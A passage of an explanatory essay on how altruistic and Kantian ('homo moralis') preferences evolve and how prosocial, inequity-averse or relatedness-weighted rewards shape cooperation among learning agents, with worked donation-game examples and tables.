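so *homo moralis* helps when κb > c, which is the altruist's condition with κ in place of α. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is again 1/3. If the two weights are equal, nobody could tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play this game.

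*Homo moralis* and altruists can also be hard to distinguish in other games. In one of Alger and Weibull's examples, a Prisoner's Dilemma pays 5 each for mutual cooperation, 3 each for mutual defection, 7 for defecting against a cooperator and 2 for cooperating with a defector. *Homo moralis* never cooperates when κ is 1/4 or less, always cooperates when κ is 2/3 or more, and randomises in between. At κ = 1/2 it cooperates two-thirds of the time, and so do altruists with α = 1/2 when they all play the same way. Selfishness is also safer here than in many games, because selfish players and *homo moralis* both always defect if the index of assortativity is below 1/4, so selection cannot separate them.

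### Where altruists and Kantians differ

A coordination game separates the two motives. Two players each choose A or B. They get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. Suppose the other player will choose B.

| | Choose A | Choose B |
|---|---|---|
| **Own payoff** | 0 | 1 |
| **Full altruist's utility (α = 1)** | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| **Full Kantian's utility (κ = 1)** | 2 | 1 |

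The altruist chooses B, because that is better for both players. The Kantian chooses A, because A would be best if everyone chose it, and as a result both players get nothing. A less committed *homo moralis* also chooses A if κ is above 1/2.

The Kantian's choice is bad for the partner it actually has, but it can get a population out of a bad convention. If almost everyone chooses B, the few players who choose A get 2 when they meet each other and 0 otherwise. When more than half of their partners also choose A, they average more than 1 and spread. Altruists who expect their partners to choose B would keep choosing B, however much they care.

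Alger and Weibull give an example, suggested by Ariel Rubinstein, in which people would rather meet a selfish visitor than a Kantian one. Two players each choose action A or B. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they choose the same action, both get nothing. In one country, everybody chooses A and gets nothing. A selfish visitor chooses B to get 1, which gives the local partner 2. A full altruist does the same. A full Kantian tosses a coin, because that is the best rule if both players follow it, so the local partner gets only 1 on average.

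*Homo moralis* therefore does not care about others in the sense used so far. Its utility combines its actual payoff with the payoff it would get if its partner copied it, and leaves out the partner's actual payoff. Selection under these conditions can produce an agent that behaves generously in the donation game without any direct interest in the recipient.

Some evidence suggests that people reason in a similar way. Alger and Weibull cite an early Prisoner's Dilemma experiment by Bolle and Ockenfels, in which individual moral standards explained behaviour better than altruism did. They also note that participants in experiments often say they chose as they did because they wanted to do the right thing. But people may say this whatever their motive, and Alger and Weibull regard the predictive power of *homo moralis* as an open question.

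### Where assortment comes from

The stable degree of morality equals the index of assortativity, so it depends on who meets whom. Kinship is one source of assortment, but people also tend to deal with others who share their language, profession or neighbourhood. If new values spread within such groups, people who hold them will meet each other more often than they would by chance, even though nobody can see anyone else's values.

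Alger and Weibull illustrate this with business students. Suppose a new ethics course influences 40 students in a class of 100, and half of all graduates later go into business with a classmate. An influenced graduate then has about a 20% chance that their partner was influenced too. With b = 3 and c = 1, this is below the 1/3 that helping requires. Even if four-fifths of graduates went into business with a classmate, the chance would be about 32%.

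A person's degree of morality can vary by setting, and may be high within the family but low in an anonymous market, for example. If people can recognise group membership, the model predicts that they will be moral towards their own group and selfish towards outsiders. However, the stable degree of morality, κ, doesn't depend on the payoffs. A fine for defecting would change how *homo moralis* behaves, but selection would not reduce its morality as long as people kept meeting in the same way.

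*How Natural Selection Can Create Both Self- and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Grund, Waloszek and Helbing, 2013) simulates another source of assortment, offspring that settle near their parents. Agents on a grid played a Prisoner's Dilemma with up to eight neighbours. Each agent inherited a "friendliness", the weight it put on its neighbours' payoffs, with the remaining weight on its own. Reproduction depended only on an agent's own payoff. All agents began with no friendliness, and mutations usually made offspring less friendly than their parents.

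Selfishness persisted when offspring moved to random sites, but when they settled in the nearest empty site, friendliness suddenly spread after some time. Mutual cooperation yielded 1, mutual defection 0, defecting against a cooperator 1.1 and cooperating with a defector −1. With these payoffs, agents whose friendliness was above 0.48 always cooperated, and those between 0.05 and 0.48 cooperated if enough of their neighbours had done so in the previous round. Friendliness spread quickly because one unconditional cooperator could set off a wave of cooperation among moderately friendly neighbours.

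The donation game has no such middle range, because an agent's decision doesn't depend on what the others do. The simulation also let every survivor on the grid compete to replace agents that died. This probably helped friendliness spread, because competition among neighbouring relatives can cancel the advantage of helping them.

### Choosing a partner

People can also create assortment by choosing their partners. Suppose everyone in the donation game can see everyone else's preferences and switch partners. Two players with α = 1 help each other and produce a total payoff of 4, while one such player paired with a selfish player produces a total of only 2. The players with α = 1 therefore pair up with each other, leaving the selfish players to defect among themselves and get 0.

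A player with equal concern for both players can still be exploited in other games. Suppose a pair does best when one player leads and the other follows, which gives the leader 5 and the follower 1. A player with α = 1 cares only about the total of 6 and is content to follow every time, so a selfish partner can always lead.

Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, modelled such cases with players who look for partners and agree on how to play. Neither selfish players nor those who maximise the pair's total payoff always do well, and for any fixed α between 0 and 1, there is a game in which selection works against it. They identified two preferences that do at least as well as any competitor in every game they considered, provided preferences are visible.

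Wang and Wu call players with the first preference "morally constrained selfish". These players insist on the highest total payoff and, among the ways of achieving it, seek the best outcome for themselves. In the game with a leader and a follower, they would leave a partner who always led and find one who would take turns leading, which gives each player an average payoff of 3. Players with the second preference, called "parochial efficient", maximise the pair's total payoff if the partner has the same preference and get no utility from being paired with anyone else.

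Only the parochial preference keeps its advantage in every game when preferences are hidden. A morally constrained selfish player may stay with a bad partner because proposing a new partnership might attract someone who won't play as agreed. A parochial player gets no utility from a partner of another type, so it loses nothing by looking for its own kind.

This comes closer to selecting for care than *homo moralis* does, since parochial players value a partner's actual payoff as much as their own. But they care about nobody outside their own type. Wang and Wu also assume that players correctly estimate which types they are likely to meet and that finding a new partner takes no time or effort. Assortment would be weaker if searching were slow or difficult.

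Selection need not produce concern only for one's own kind. According to Wang and Wu, a 2026 paper by Avataneo finds that selection favours universal preferences when people are unlikely to interact repeatedly with the same partner, and particular preferences when repeated interaction is likely.

### Would evolved helpers want others to do well?

In the donation game, an altruist with α = 1/2, a *homo moralis* with κ = 1/2 and an agent that enjoys the act of helping all behave the same way. They therefore have the same average payoff, so selection cannot favor one over another. This is consistent with the theorem about *homo moralis*, which covers only competitors that behave differently.

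The word "ultimate" is confusing here because biologists and philosophers use it differently. Biologists use it for the evolutionary explanation of a behaviour, as opposed to the "proximate" mechanism that produces it. A desire is ultimate in the philosopher's sense if it is not a means to anything else, so a desire for another's good can be ultimate even though it evolved because it increased its owner's fitness.

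Alger and Weibull make the biologist's distinction when they discuss gifts from rich to poor. In their model, two people are equally likely to be the rich one, and extra wealth adds less to fitness the more a person has. If fitness rises with the logarithm of wealth, and one person has 9 and the other 3, a rich *homo moralis* gives nothing when κ is at most 1/3, gives 1 at κ = 1/2 and gives 3 at κ = 1. The giver may be thinking only about fairness, but such giving evolves because it protects people with the same preference when they are poor.

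In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson tried to infer motives from evolution. Using parental care as their main example, they compared two mechanisms that could make a creature help. The first is an ultimate desire for the other's welfare, and the second is an ultimate desire for pleasure and the avoidance of pain, combined with a belief that helping will bring these about. They argued that selection could have produced either mechanism and that neither would take much more energy than the other, but that a direct desire for the other's welfare would be more reliable. They concluded that people probably have both kinds of ultimate desire.

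The argument about reliability also applies to siblings. Suppose a sister notices 95% of the times her brother needs help. If she wants him to do well, she helps every time she notices. If she only wants to avoid feeling bad, she must also feel bad each time and believe that helping is the best way to stop it. If this extra step fails one time in ten, she helps only 85.5% of the times he needs it. With b = 3 and c = 1, each missed opportunity lowers her inclusive fitness by 0.5. Looking away might also make her feel better, without any effort.

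The philosopher Stephen Stich replied in 2007 that the indirect mechanism need not be so fragile. Selection could have given people a built-in belief, resistant to evidence and argument, that they will feel terrible unless they help. They would then help just as reliably, but their ultimate desire would still be to avoid feeling bad. Armin Schulz has defended a different version of the evolutionary argument, in which direct concern for others saves the time and effort of working out whether helping serves one's own ends.

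Stich's reply weakens the argument from reliability, but it relies on a belief that nothing can revise. That is an odd sort of belief, and selection would have had to produce it as well as the desire. Schulz's version depends on how much thought the indirect route takes, which is a question for psychology. Neither gives a strong reason to think that all evolved helping is ultimately selfish.

How widely evolved concern extends depends partly on how much being selective reduces fitness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that undiscriminating concern could have evolved if our ancestors had few opportunities to waste help on outsiders. For example, if 90% of the individuals an animal meets are full siblings and the rest are unrelated, helping only siblings gains an average of 0.45 in inclusive fitness per encounter, and helping everyone gains 0.35. Helping everyone is better if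 telling siblings from strangers reduces inclusive fitness by more than 0.1 per encounter.

The encyclopedia calls this area largely speculative, because a model of how concern for others could evolve doesn't show that it did evolve that way. It cites Philip Kitcher's doubt that early humans faced repeated two-person Prisoner's Dilemmas often enough for the best-known models of reciprocity to apply. People may also have acquired some of their concern for others by reflecting on their values within a culture, without any specific evolutionary pressure towards it.

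## What happens when an artificial agent is given a fixed weight on others' payoffs?

A designer who can write any objective might ask why evolution matters. A trained agent with α = 1/2 has no descendants to lose, and training doesn't lower α because it changes the policy, not the reward function.

The evolutionary limits on altruism apply again when an agent's survival or replication depends on its own payoff. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, half with α = 1/2 and half with α = 0. They meet at random in one-off donation games with b = 3 and c = 1. On top of a base income of 10, the altruists earn 0.5 on average and the selfish agents 1.5. If the company makes next month's copies in proportion to earnings, the altruists' share drops from 50% to 47.7% and keeps falling, so the company unintentionally selects for selfishness. If it instead credited each agent with its effect on everyone's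 earnings, each act of help would count as a gain of 2, and the altruists' share would grow.

Customers who replace low-earning agents have the same effect as a company that copies high-earning ones. A partner can exploit an agent without any copying, once it learns that the agent always helps. If nobody copies or replaces agents according to their payoffs, and nobody exploits them, evolutionary theory sets no limit on the weight α. The designer still has to find out whether agents with this reward learn to cooperate.

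### Prosocial agents in a stag hunt

The stag hunt is an easy test, because cooperation requires trust but no sacrifice. Each of two players either hunts a stag or forages. Two hunters get 2 each, and a forager gets 1 whatever the other does. Suppose the stag gores anyone who hunts alone, for a payoff of −2. Both hunting and both foraging are equilibria, so a player's choice depends on how likely the other is to hunt. A player with weight α does better by hunting if this probability is at least

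3 / (4(1 + α))

In this stag hunt, a selfish player does better by hunting only if the chance that the partner hunts is above 75%. That threshold falls to 50% when the player gives the partner's payoff half the weight of its own (α = 1/2), and to 37.5% when it weights them equally (α = 1). It falls because foraging leaves a hunting partner to face the stag alone, and a prosocial player counts that harm.

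Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, proved that a fixed weight on a partner's payoff makes mutual hunting easier to reach in any two-player Stag Hunt. They then trained pairs of agents with this weight, α, set to 0 or 1 (1 is 0.5 in their notation, where the weight is a share of the total). Making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial. The prosocial agent also raised its own long-run payoff, because its partner learned to hunt too. A company that copied its highest-earning agents could therefore end up keeping prosocial agents of this kind.

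The result depended on the game. With five agents, one prosocial agent made a large difference at the centre of a star-shaped network, but not when all five were connected to each other. In another game, each of five players chose an effort from 0 to 5 and received a multiple of the lowest effort anyone had chosen, minus a deduction for their own effort. Agents coordinated poorly on the best outcome even when all five were prosocial. If everyone chooses 2, a player who moves to 3 loses 1 and nobody gains, because the lowest effort is still 2. No value of α makes that move worthwhile, which may explain the poor coordination.

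What agents learned by chance during training also mattered. In a grid version of the stag hunt, the stag chased the nearest agent. While agents were still moving at random, the nearest one kept running into the stag alone and learned to avoid it. As a result, a single prosocial agent helped little.

### Guilt and envy as rewards

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents a dislike of unequal outcomes instead of a weight on others' payoffs. With two players, the formula is

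utility = own payoff − E × (other's lead) − G × (own lead)

where a lead counts as zero for the player who is behind. Hughes and colleagues loosely describe the first penalty as envy and the second as guilt.

Guilt makes a player's help conditional on the other player's help. In the donation game, a player who defects against a helper gets 3 while the helper gets −1, a lead of 4. With G = 1/2 and no envy, guilt subtracts half that lead, so defecting is worth 3 − 2 = 1, while helping is worth 2. Against a defector, neither choice gives the player a lead, so defecting (0) still beats helping (−1). Any G above 1/4 therefore turns the donation game into a kind of stag hunt, in which mutual help and mutual defection are both equilibria.

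The experiments used two games, similar to simple video games, in which groups of five agents collected apples worth 1 each. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby, so greedy agents can destroy the supply permanently. Agents can also fine each other, which takes 1 from the agent imposing the fine and 50 from its target. Ordinary selfish learners did badly in both games.

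Guilt worked best in Cleanup, where two of a group of five guilty agents did most of the cleaning. But it worked only if most of the group had it, and Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable". Envy worked best in Harvest, where a single envious agent kept the apples growing by fining agents that took too many, but the group lost a large part of its earnings to fines.

Delaying the guilt and envy penalties removed their benefits. An agent that overharvests gains at once and suffers only later, when the apples run out, and this delayed harm is hard for a learning algorithm to link to the overharvesting. An immediate penalty makes the link easier to learn. Part of the improvement came from better learning rather than from a lasting difference in what the agents valued, so these results don't test altruism alone.

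### When everyone is an altruist

In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) borrowed a measure from psychology called social value orientation, an angle that sets an agent's target split of reward between itself and others. At 0° the target is all the reward for the agent, at 45° it is a reward equal to the others' average, and at 90° it is all the reward for the others. The agent's utility falls as the actual split moves away from this target.

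Each trained population had 30 agents, which played in random groups of five. The table gives a group's total reward and an equality score, where 1 means equal rewards and 0 means one agent receives everything. HarvestPatch is a variant of Harvest.

| Population | HarvestPatch reward | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup reward | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
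| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The pure altruists earned a lot of reward as a group in HarvestPatch but divided it very unequally. Every agent wanted the others to have the apples, but some agents still had to eat them. A few therefore specialised in collecting the reward, against their own preferences, while most supported the group.

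McKee and colleagues conclude that diverse populations avoid this problem. Their evidence for diversity itself is weaker than it looks in the table, because they did not train a population in which every agent was at 75°. The mixed population may have done well only because its members kept some interest in their own reward. A direct comparison is possible at an average of 45°, where the mixed populations earned 764 in HarvestPatch and 6 in Cleanup, not much more than the uniform ones.

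Another way to prevent extreme inequality is to make the utility function penalize it. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura et al., 2022) uses a formula that ranges from a weighted average of two rewards to the smaller of the two. An intermediate setting with equal weights gives the harmonic mean, so rewards of 2 and 2 have a value of 2, but rewards of 3 and 1 have a value of only 1.5, although the total is the same. The formula uses expected future rewards instead of past ones. In Cleanup and Harvest, agents using this formula earned more and shared it more equally than both selfish and inequity-averse agents.

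### How much reward must agents share?

These experiments showed that prosocial rewards can produce cooperation, but researchers mostly chose the weights by trial and error. More recent work measures how large the weight has to be to produce cooperation.

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) considers agents that sign a contract to keep a share s of their own payoff and divide the rest equally among the others. Its Prisoner's Dilemma is the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, plus a constant added to every payoff. Helping reduces what a player keeps of its own payoff by s and gives it 3(1 − s) from the other's gain, so helping is dominant when s is below 3/4. An agent that keeps exactly 3/4 values the other's payoff a third as much as its own, which is the usual threshold, α = c/b = 1/3.

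As the number of players grows, each agent can keep a smaller share of its own payoff, but the weight it must place on each other player's payoff, relative to its own, stays the same. Suppose a helper's gift of 3 is split equally among the other players. With three players, each can keep up to 3/5 of its payoff and must give 1/5 to each of the others, again a ratio of 1/3. With seven players, each can keep only 1/3, so an agent in a large group must give away most of its payoff even though its concern for any one member is no greater than in a pair.

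Players can give away less of their payoffs if the contract takes into account who can help whom. Suppose A can help only B, B can help only C, and C can help only A. Each player then needs to give 1/4 of its payoff to the player who can help it and nothing to the other, so it keeps 3/4. These shares stay the same however many players are in the ring.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, used training to estimate the threshold in games like Cleanup, where nobody can calculate it from a payoff table. They first let seven agents learn selfish habits, then made them share increasing amounts of their reward until the group's reward matched the highest it reached at any level of sharing. They repeated this from five random starting points. The last column converts the shares into the weight each agent places on every other agent's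 reward.

| Game | Largest share an agent can keep | Equivalent α |
|---|---|---|
| Donation game, two players | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Donation game, seven players | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Commons Harvest | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.40 |
| Clean Up | 0.25 to 0.29 | 0.40 to 0.50 |

The two learned games need weights only slightly above the threshold in the running example. A small change in sharing can also make a large difference. In Commons Harvest, the group's average reward rose from 295 to 540 when the share each agent kept fell from 0.33 to 0.29.

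These estimates apply to agents that are already selfish. Agents that had learned the game alone before meeting the others also became cooperative when they kept slightly more of their own reward, though more slowly. Willis and colleagues found that sharing did not help in a third game, because selfish agents already had good reason to cooperate.

A contract and a fixed weight can produce the same behaviour but different earnings. If a contract in the donation game has each player keep 70% of their payoff and transfer 30% to the other, two helpers get 2 each. If only one helps, the helper gets 0.2 and the defector 1.8, instead of the −1 and 3 they would get without the contract. Under the contract, helping earns more whatever the other player does, so a company that copied its best earners would favour agents that help. An agent with the equivalent fixed weight, α = 0.43, would also help,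 but it would still earn −1 against a defector. This is why Willis and colleagues say that prosocial rewards may not be rational for independent, self-interested agents to adopt. However, the contract requires someone to enforce it and payoffs in a currency that everyone values equally.

### Agents that cannot see others' rewards

The agents with guilt, envy or a social value orientation received each other's rewards as numbers. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, point out that such numbers rarely exist outside a simulation. Their agents see what others do and what happens to them, but not the rewards they receive. Each agent learns to predict its own reward and uses the same predictor to estimate the others' rewards, as if it were in their place.

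One test was a game in which five agents try to leave a room. The door opens only if three of them pull a lever in the same step. Each agent that pulls it loses 1, and each agent at the door then gets 10. The best possible total is 17, reached when three agents pull the lever and the other two are at the door (2 × 10 − 3). Selfish agents never learned to pull the lever. Agents that could see others' real rewards reached 17, as did the best of the agents that estimated them. But within these groups, the same three agents pulled the lever in every episode.

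The division of work was just as uneven in Clean Up. The most productive group had five benevolent agents that saw the real rewards and gained utility whenever the others' average reward rose. They collected 1,530 apples per episode, but the poorest agent got nothing, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. A group of inequity-averse agents that estimated others' rewards collected about 12% fewer apples, but each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples.

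Those agents also used a forecast of how well each of the others was likely to do. Without it, an agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor, even though apples are about to grow for it. But when the agents could see only part of the map, the forecast led them to react to inequalities that did not exist, and cooperation collapsed. Purely benevolent agents coped better, at least when the estimates changed how strongly training reinforced each action rather than the reward itself.

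Mohamed and colleagues also tested a case where two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 and the others at 1. An agent that assumes others value apples as it does cannot detect this difference. Oddly, agents that saw the real rewards did not adjust to it either. Both groups ate about the same number of apples, so the agents that valued them more ended up with about twice the reward.

Designers also have to choose the size of the weight. *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026) derives a guilt weight from published data on human guilt instead of setting it by hand, and reports that this brings agents' choices closer to people's. That is a reasonable aim for a model of human behaviour, but less obviously right for an assistant, which may need to be more or less altruistic than the average person.

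### The partner who never helps back

In the donation game, an agent that puts a weight of α = 1/2 on its partner's payoff helps in every round, whatever its partner does. With a selfish partner, the agent loses 1 each round and the partner gains 3. The agent counts half of that gain, so its utility rises by 50 over 100 rounds, and further training on that reward will not teach it to stop helping.

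The pair gains 2 a round when only the agent helps and would gain 4 if the partner helped too. A designer who cares only about total welfare might accept the smaller gain, but unconditional help removes the partner's reason to contribute. If the agent helped only partners who helped in return, a selfish partner would do better by helping, provided the chance of another round is at least 1/3.

A weight (α) above 1 creates a different problem, because the agent will make some sacrifices that lower the pair's total payoff. At α = 2, for example, it would give up 1 to provide a benefit of only 0.6. Peysakhovich and Lerer kept α at or below 1 in their experiments so that agents would sacrifice their own payoff only when this raised the total.

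### The Samaritan's dilemma

Someone who is known to help the needy also gives others less reason to avoid becoming needy. The economist James Buchanan called this the Samaritan's dilemma in 1975.

Suppose a person can secure a benefit of 3 without help by spending 0.5 on preparation. If they don't prepare, they get the benefit only if an agent spends 1 to help them.

| | Person's payoff | Agent's payoff | Total |
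|---|---|---|---|
| **Person prepares** | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| **Doesn't prepare, agent helps** | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| **Doesn't prepare, agent refuses** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A selfish agent would refuse to help, so the person would prepare. An agent that puts a weight of α = 1/2 on the person's payoff helps, because half of the person's gain of 3 is more than the 1 the agent gives up. The person can predict this and doesn't prepare, which reduces the total payoff from 2.5 to 2. The agent would have preferred the person to prepare, since its own utility falls from 1.25 to 0.5. It could threaten to refuse, but nobody who knew its reward would believe the threat.

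A designer can remedy this by fixing the agent's policy in advance, which a human Samaritan often cannot do. If the policy were never to help people who could have prepared, preparing would be worthwhile. But the agent would need to identify those people, and it would have to refuse them help even when helping would do more good at the time.

### Does altruism weaken threats?

Cooperation in repeated games relies on the threat to stop helping. In *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* (1988), Douglas Bernheim and Oded Stark argued that altruism can undermine cooperation by making punishment milder. Two people who care about each other may treat each other fairly well even after a betrayal, so neither has much to fear from betraying the other.

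The donation game allows a simple check. Suppose both players have the same weight α, with α below c/b, and both play Grim, never helping again after a defection. Mutual help gives each player a utility of (1 + α)(b − c) per round. A player who defects gets b − αc once and 0 afterwards. If δ is the chance of another round, helping is at least as good when

(1 + α)(b − c) / (1 − δ) ≥ b − αc

which simplifies to

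δ ≥ (c − αb) / (b − αc)

With b = 3 and c = 1, the δ required to sustain cooperation is 0.33 for selfish players, 0.24 at α = 0.1, 0.14 at α = 0.2 and 0.04 at α = 0.3. Altruism makes cooperation easier here because it reduces the gain from exploiting the partner. The punishment is no milder, since players with α below 1/3 still defect completely once cooperation has broken down. At α = 1/3 and above, players don't need the threat of punishment to cooperate.

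The result reverses if players can still spend 1 to give 3 but can also spend 0.2 to give 2. Selfish players give nothing in a single round, so Grim still requires a δ of 1/3. Players with α = 0.2 choose the smaller option in a single round, because they value the other player's gain of 2 at 0.4, which is more than the 0.2 they spend. After a betrayal they would go on giving each other 2, for a payoff of 1.8 each, only slightly less than the 2 they get from full cooperation.

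| | Selfish players | Players with α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Utility from full cooperation** | 2 | 2.4 |
| **Utility from the best betrayal** | 3 | 3 |
| **Utility per round after a betrayal** | 0 | 2.16 |
| **Required δ** | 0.33 | 0.71 |

If δ is 1/2, selfish players can sustain full cooperation with this threat, but altruists cannot and get 1.8 each instead of 2. The loss is small, and if the players were certain never to meet again, the altruists would still get 1.8 while the selfish players would get nothing. Bernheim and Stark's effect is therefore real but depends on the game. It arises when altruists do fairly well without full cooperation.

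Mixed pairs are more vulnerable to exploitation. An agent with α = 1/2 that stopped helping a selfish partner would lower its own utility by 0.5 in every round, so its threat to stop is weak. An agent with α = 0.3 loses nothing by refusing, because helping would lower its utility by 0.1. In a repeated donation game, a designer worried about exploitation could therefore choose a weight just under 1/3 and rely on reciprocity to sustain helping.

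### A machine with no payoff of its own

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes a more radical design, in which the machine aims only to satisfy human preferences and gives no weight to its own payoff. It starts out uncertain what people want and learns this from their behaviour. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues had earlier described such a relationship as a game in which a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows. Researchers now call these "assistance games".

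The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to ask before acting. Suppose an action would be worth 3 to a person with probability 3/4 and −5 with probability 1/4. Acting at once has an expected value of 1. Asking first has an expected value of 2.25 if the person refuses whenever the action would be harmful, or 1.75 if answering also takes time worth 0.5, so the machine asks. If it were certain the action was worth 3, it would act without asking, because the question would only waste the person's time. The same reasoning can lead an uncertain machine to let people switch it off.

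This depends on people giving good answers. If the person answered wrongly 30% of the time, asking would be worth only 0.7, and the machine would do better by acting on its own estimate.

Russell's design removes some of the earlier problems. A person who takes 3 a round from the machine isn't exploiting it, because it has no interests to harm. The machine also doesn't have to assume that others value things as it does, which was the weakness of agents that estimate others' rewards from their own. However, the cost c remains even when the machine ignores its own payoff, because the electricity, money and computing time it uses belong to somebody. A machine that ignored these costs would spend 1 to give someone 0.1, so the designer has to count them as losses to the people who bear them. The Samaritan's dilemma also remains. A machine that always helps can leave people less able to manage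 without it, unless it learns that they care about that too.

Fixing the weight on others' payoffs doesn't determine whose payoffs count. Suppose two people each own a machine that serves only its owner, and the machines play the donation game on their behalf. Helping would lower a machine's own owner's payoff by 1, so both machines defect and the owners get nothing. This is the same dilemma that selfish players face, although neither machine has a selfish motive.

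Machines that gave both owners equal weight would help each other. But such a machine would also give up its owner's money for any stranger who gained more than the owner lost. Buyers might prefer a more loyal model, and their choices would then select against the impartial one, just as a company would by copying its best earners. A designer could choose weights in between, for example by making them depend on similarity, but deciding to build an altruistic machine doesn't determine which weights to use.

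Comparing people's payoffs is just as difficult. If one person gains 2 from an apple and another gains 1, a machine that maximises the total gives every apple to the first. That person may enjoy apples twice as much, or may only act as if they do. Behaviour shows that someone prefers an apple to a pear, and even how much they would pay for it, but a rich person can pay more without enjoying it more. People who knew how the machine worked would also have a reason to exaggerate. In the apple-collecting experiments, the programmers set these values themselves, so they knew that an apple was worth twice as much to two of the agents.

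## Can relatedness be written into an artificial agent's reward?

A designer can calculate the weights from how similar the agents are instead of choosing one for every pair. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé give each agent a string of artificial genes and make it value other agents' payoffs in proportion to the genes they share.

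### The inclusive reward

The similarity between two agents, h, is the share of positions at which their strings match. For example, 1111 and 1110 match at three positions out of four, so h is 3/4. When two agents play a game, each receives an "inclusive reward":

reward = own payoff + h × other's payoff

This is the weighted sum from earlier sections, with h in place of α. Helping changes the reward by hb − c, which is positive when h is above c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, agents should help anyone who matches them at more than a third of positions.

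The weights don't divide agents into teams. Suppose A shares 60% of its genes with B and 60% with C, but B and C share only 20% with each other. With b = 3 and c = 1, A exchanges help with both, while B and C defect against each other. Rosseau and colleagues suggest that if resources were scarce, A might mediate between B and C, or side with one to eliminate the other.

### Learning whom to help

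The first experiment had 64 agents, one for each possible combination of six genes with two variants each. In every round, each agent played a Prisoner's Dilemma against every other agent and a copy of itself. Agents could tell their opponents apart but couldn't see anyone's genes. For each opponent, an agent kept running estimates of the reward from helping and from defecting, and usually chose the action with the higher estimate.

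The agents learned to help opponents whose similarity was above c/b and to defect against the rest. This happened whether they started out as helpers, defectors or a mixture. When their reward was only their own payoff, they all learned to defect.

The threshold follows from the reward by algebra, whether or not Hamilton's rule is true in biology, although the paper presents the result as a match with that rule. Hamilton's rule concerns which genes spread, but nothing reproduced in this experiment, and the genes affected behaviour only through the reward. The experiment therefore tests whether each of 64 agents can learn the best response to its reward while the others are also learning. In the donation game this is fairly easy, because the gain from helping doesn't depend on what the opponent does.

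In the second experiment, agents couldn't tell opponents apart, so each had to treat all of them alike. The agents were divided into eight communities of eight, and members of a community had the same three-gene string. Each agent had nine opponents on average, and the researchers varied how many came from its own community. This imitates limited dispersal in animals.

Agents cooperated more when more of their opponents were local and when b was larger relative to c. Some cooperated even without the inclusive reward, probably because they had learned imperfectly. Defecting always gives an agent a higher payoff for itself.

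This pattern also follows from algebra. An agent with a single policy should help if b times its opponents' average similarity is more than c. If five of its nine opponents are local, their average similarity is about 0.75, so the agent should help when b/c is above 1.34. If only one is local, the average falls to about 0.49 and the threshold rises to 2.03.

### Similarity is not relatedness

Hamilton's rule depends on how much more similar two individuals are than average. The inclusive reward ignores the average, which is the mistake behind Washburn's fallacy. Among the 64 agents, two strings drawn at random match at half their positions, so average similarity is 1/2. The formula for relatedness then becomes:

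relatedness = (h − 1/2) / (1 − 1/2) = 2h − 1

Geneticists use a formula of the same form to estimate kinship from DNA, as in *How to estimate kinship*. In *Allelic association analyses*, the average over all pairs is exactly zero.

Rosseau and colleagues do not calculate relatedness, so the table below gives it for their 64 genotypes, with b = 3 and c = 1. The last two columns show how much helping changes an agent's reward if the other agent's payoff is weighted by similarity or by relatedness.

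| Matching genes | Number of opponents | Similarity | Relatedness | Gain, similarity | Gain, relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (itself) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.17 | −0.67 | −0.5 | −3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −4 |

An agent gains by helping 42 of its 64 opponents with similarity weights, but only seven, including itself, with relatedness weights. Of the 42, 20 are no more like the agent than average.

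The two measures can also give different answers for a fairly close relative. Suppose h is 3/4 and c/b is 0.6, so that an agent gives up 1 to provide 1.67. The inclusive reward favours helping, because 3/4 is more than 0.6, but Hamilton's rule does not, because relatedness is only 1/2.

Selection would act against helping here. Suppose one of the genes makes its carriers help, half the population carries it, and everyone meets opponents with a similarity of 3/4. Then three-quarters of carriers' opponents are carriers, and so are a quarter of non-carriers' opponents. Carriers get an average payoff of 0.75 × 1.67 − 1 = 0.25, while non-carriers get 0.25 × 1.67 = 0.42. Most of the help goes to carriers, but enough reaches non-carriers to leave them better off.

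The communities experiment has the same problem. When an agent is no more likely to play a member of its own community than anyone else, its relatedness to its opponents is 0, so Hamilton's rule never favours helping, however large the benefit. But the inclusive reward still favours helping everybody once b/c is above about 2.

### Which measure should a designer use?

A designer who wants agents to cooperate should usually prefer raw similarity weights to relatedness weights. With b = 3 and c = 1, each act of help raises the total payoff by 2. If agents help only when it increases their reward, the 64 agents average a payoff of 1.31 per game with similarity weights and 0.22 with relatedness weights.

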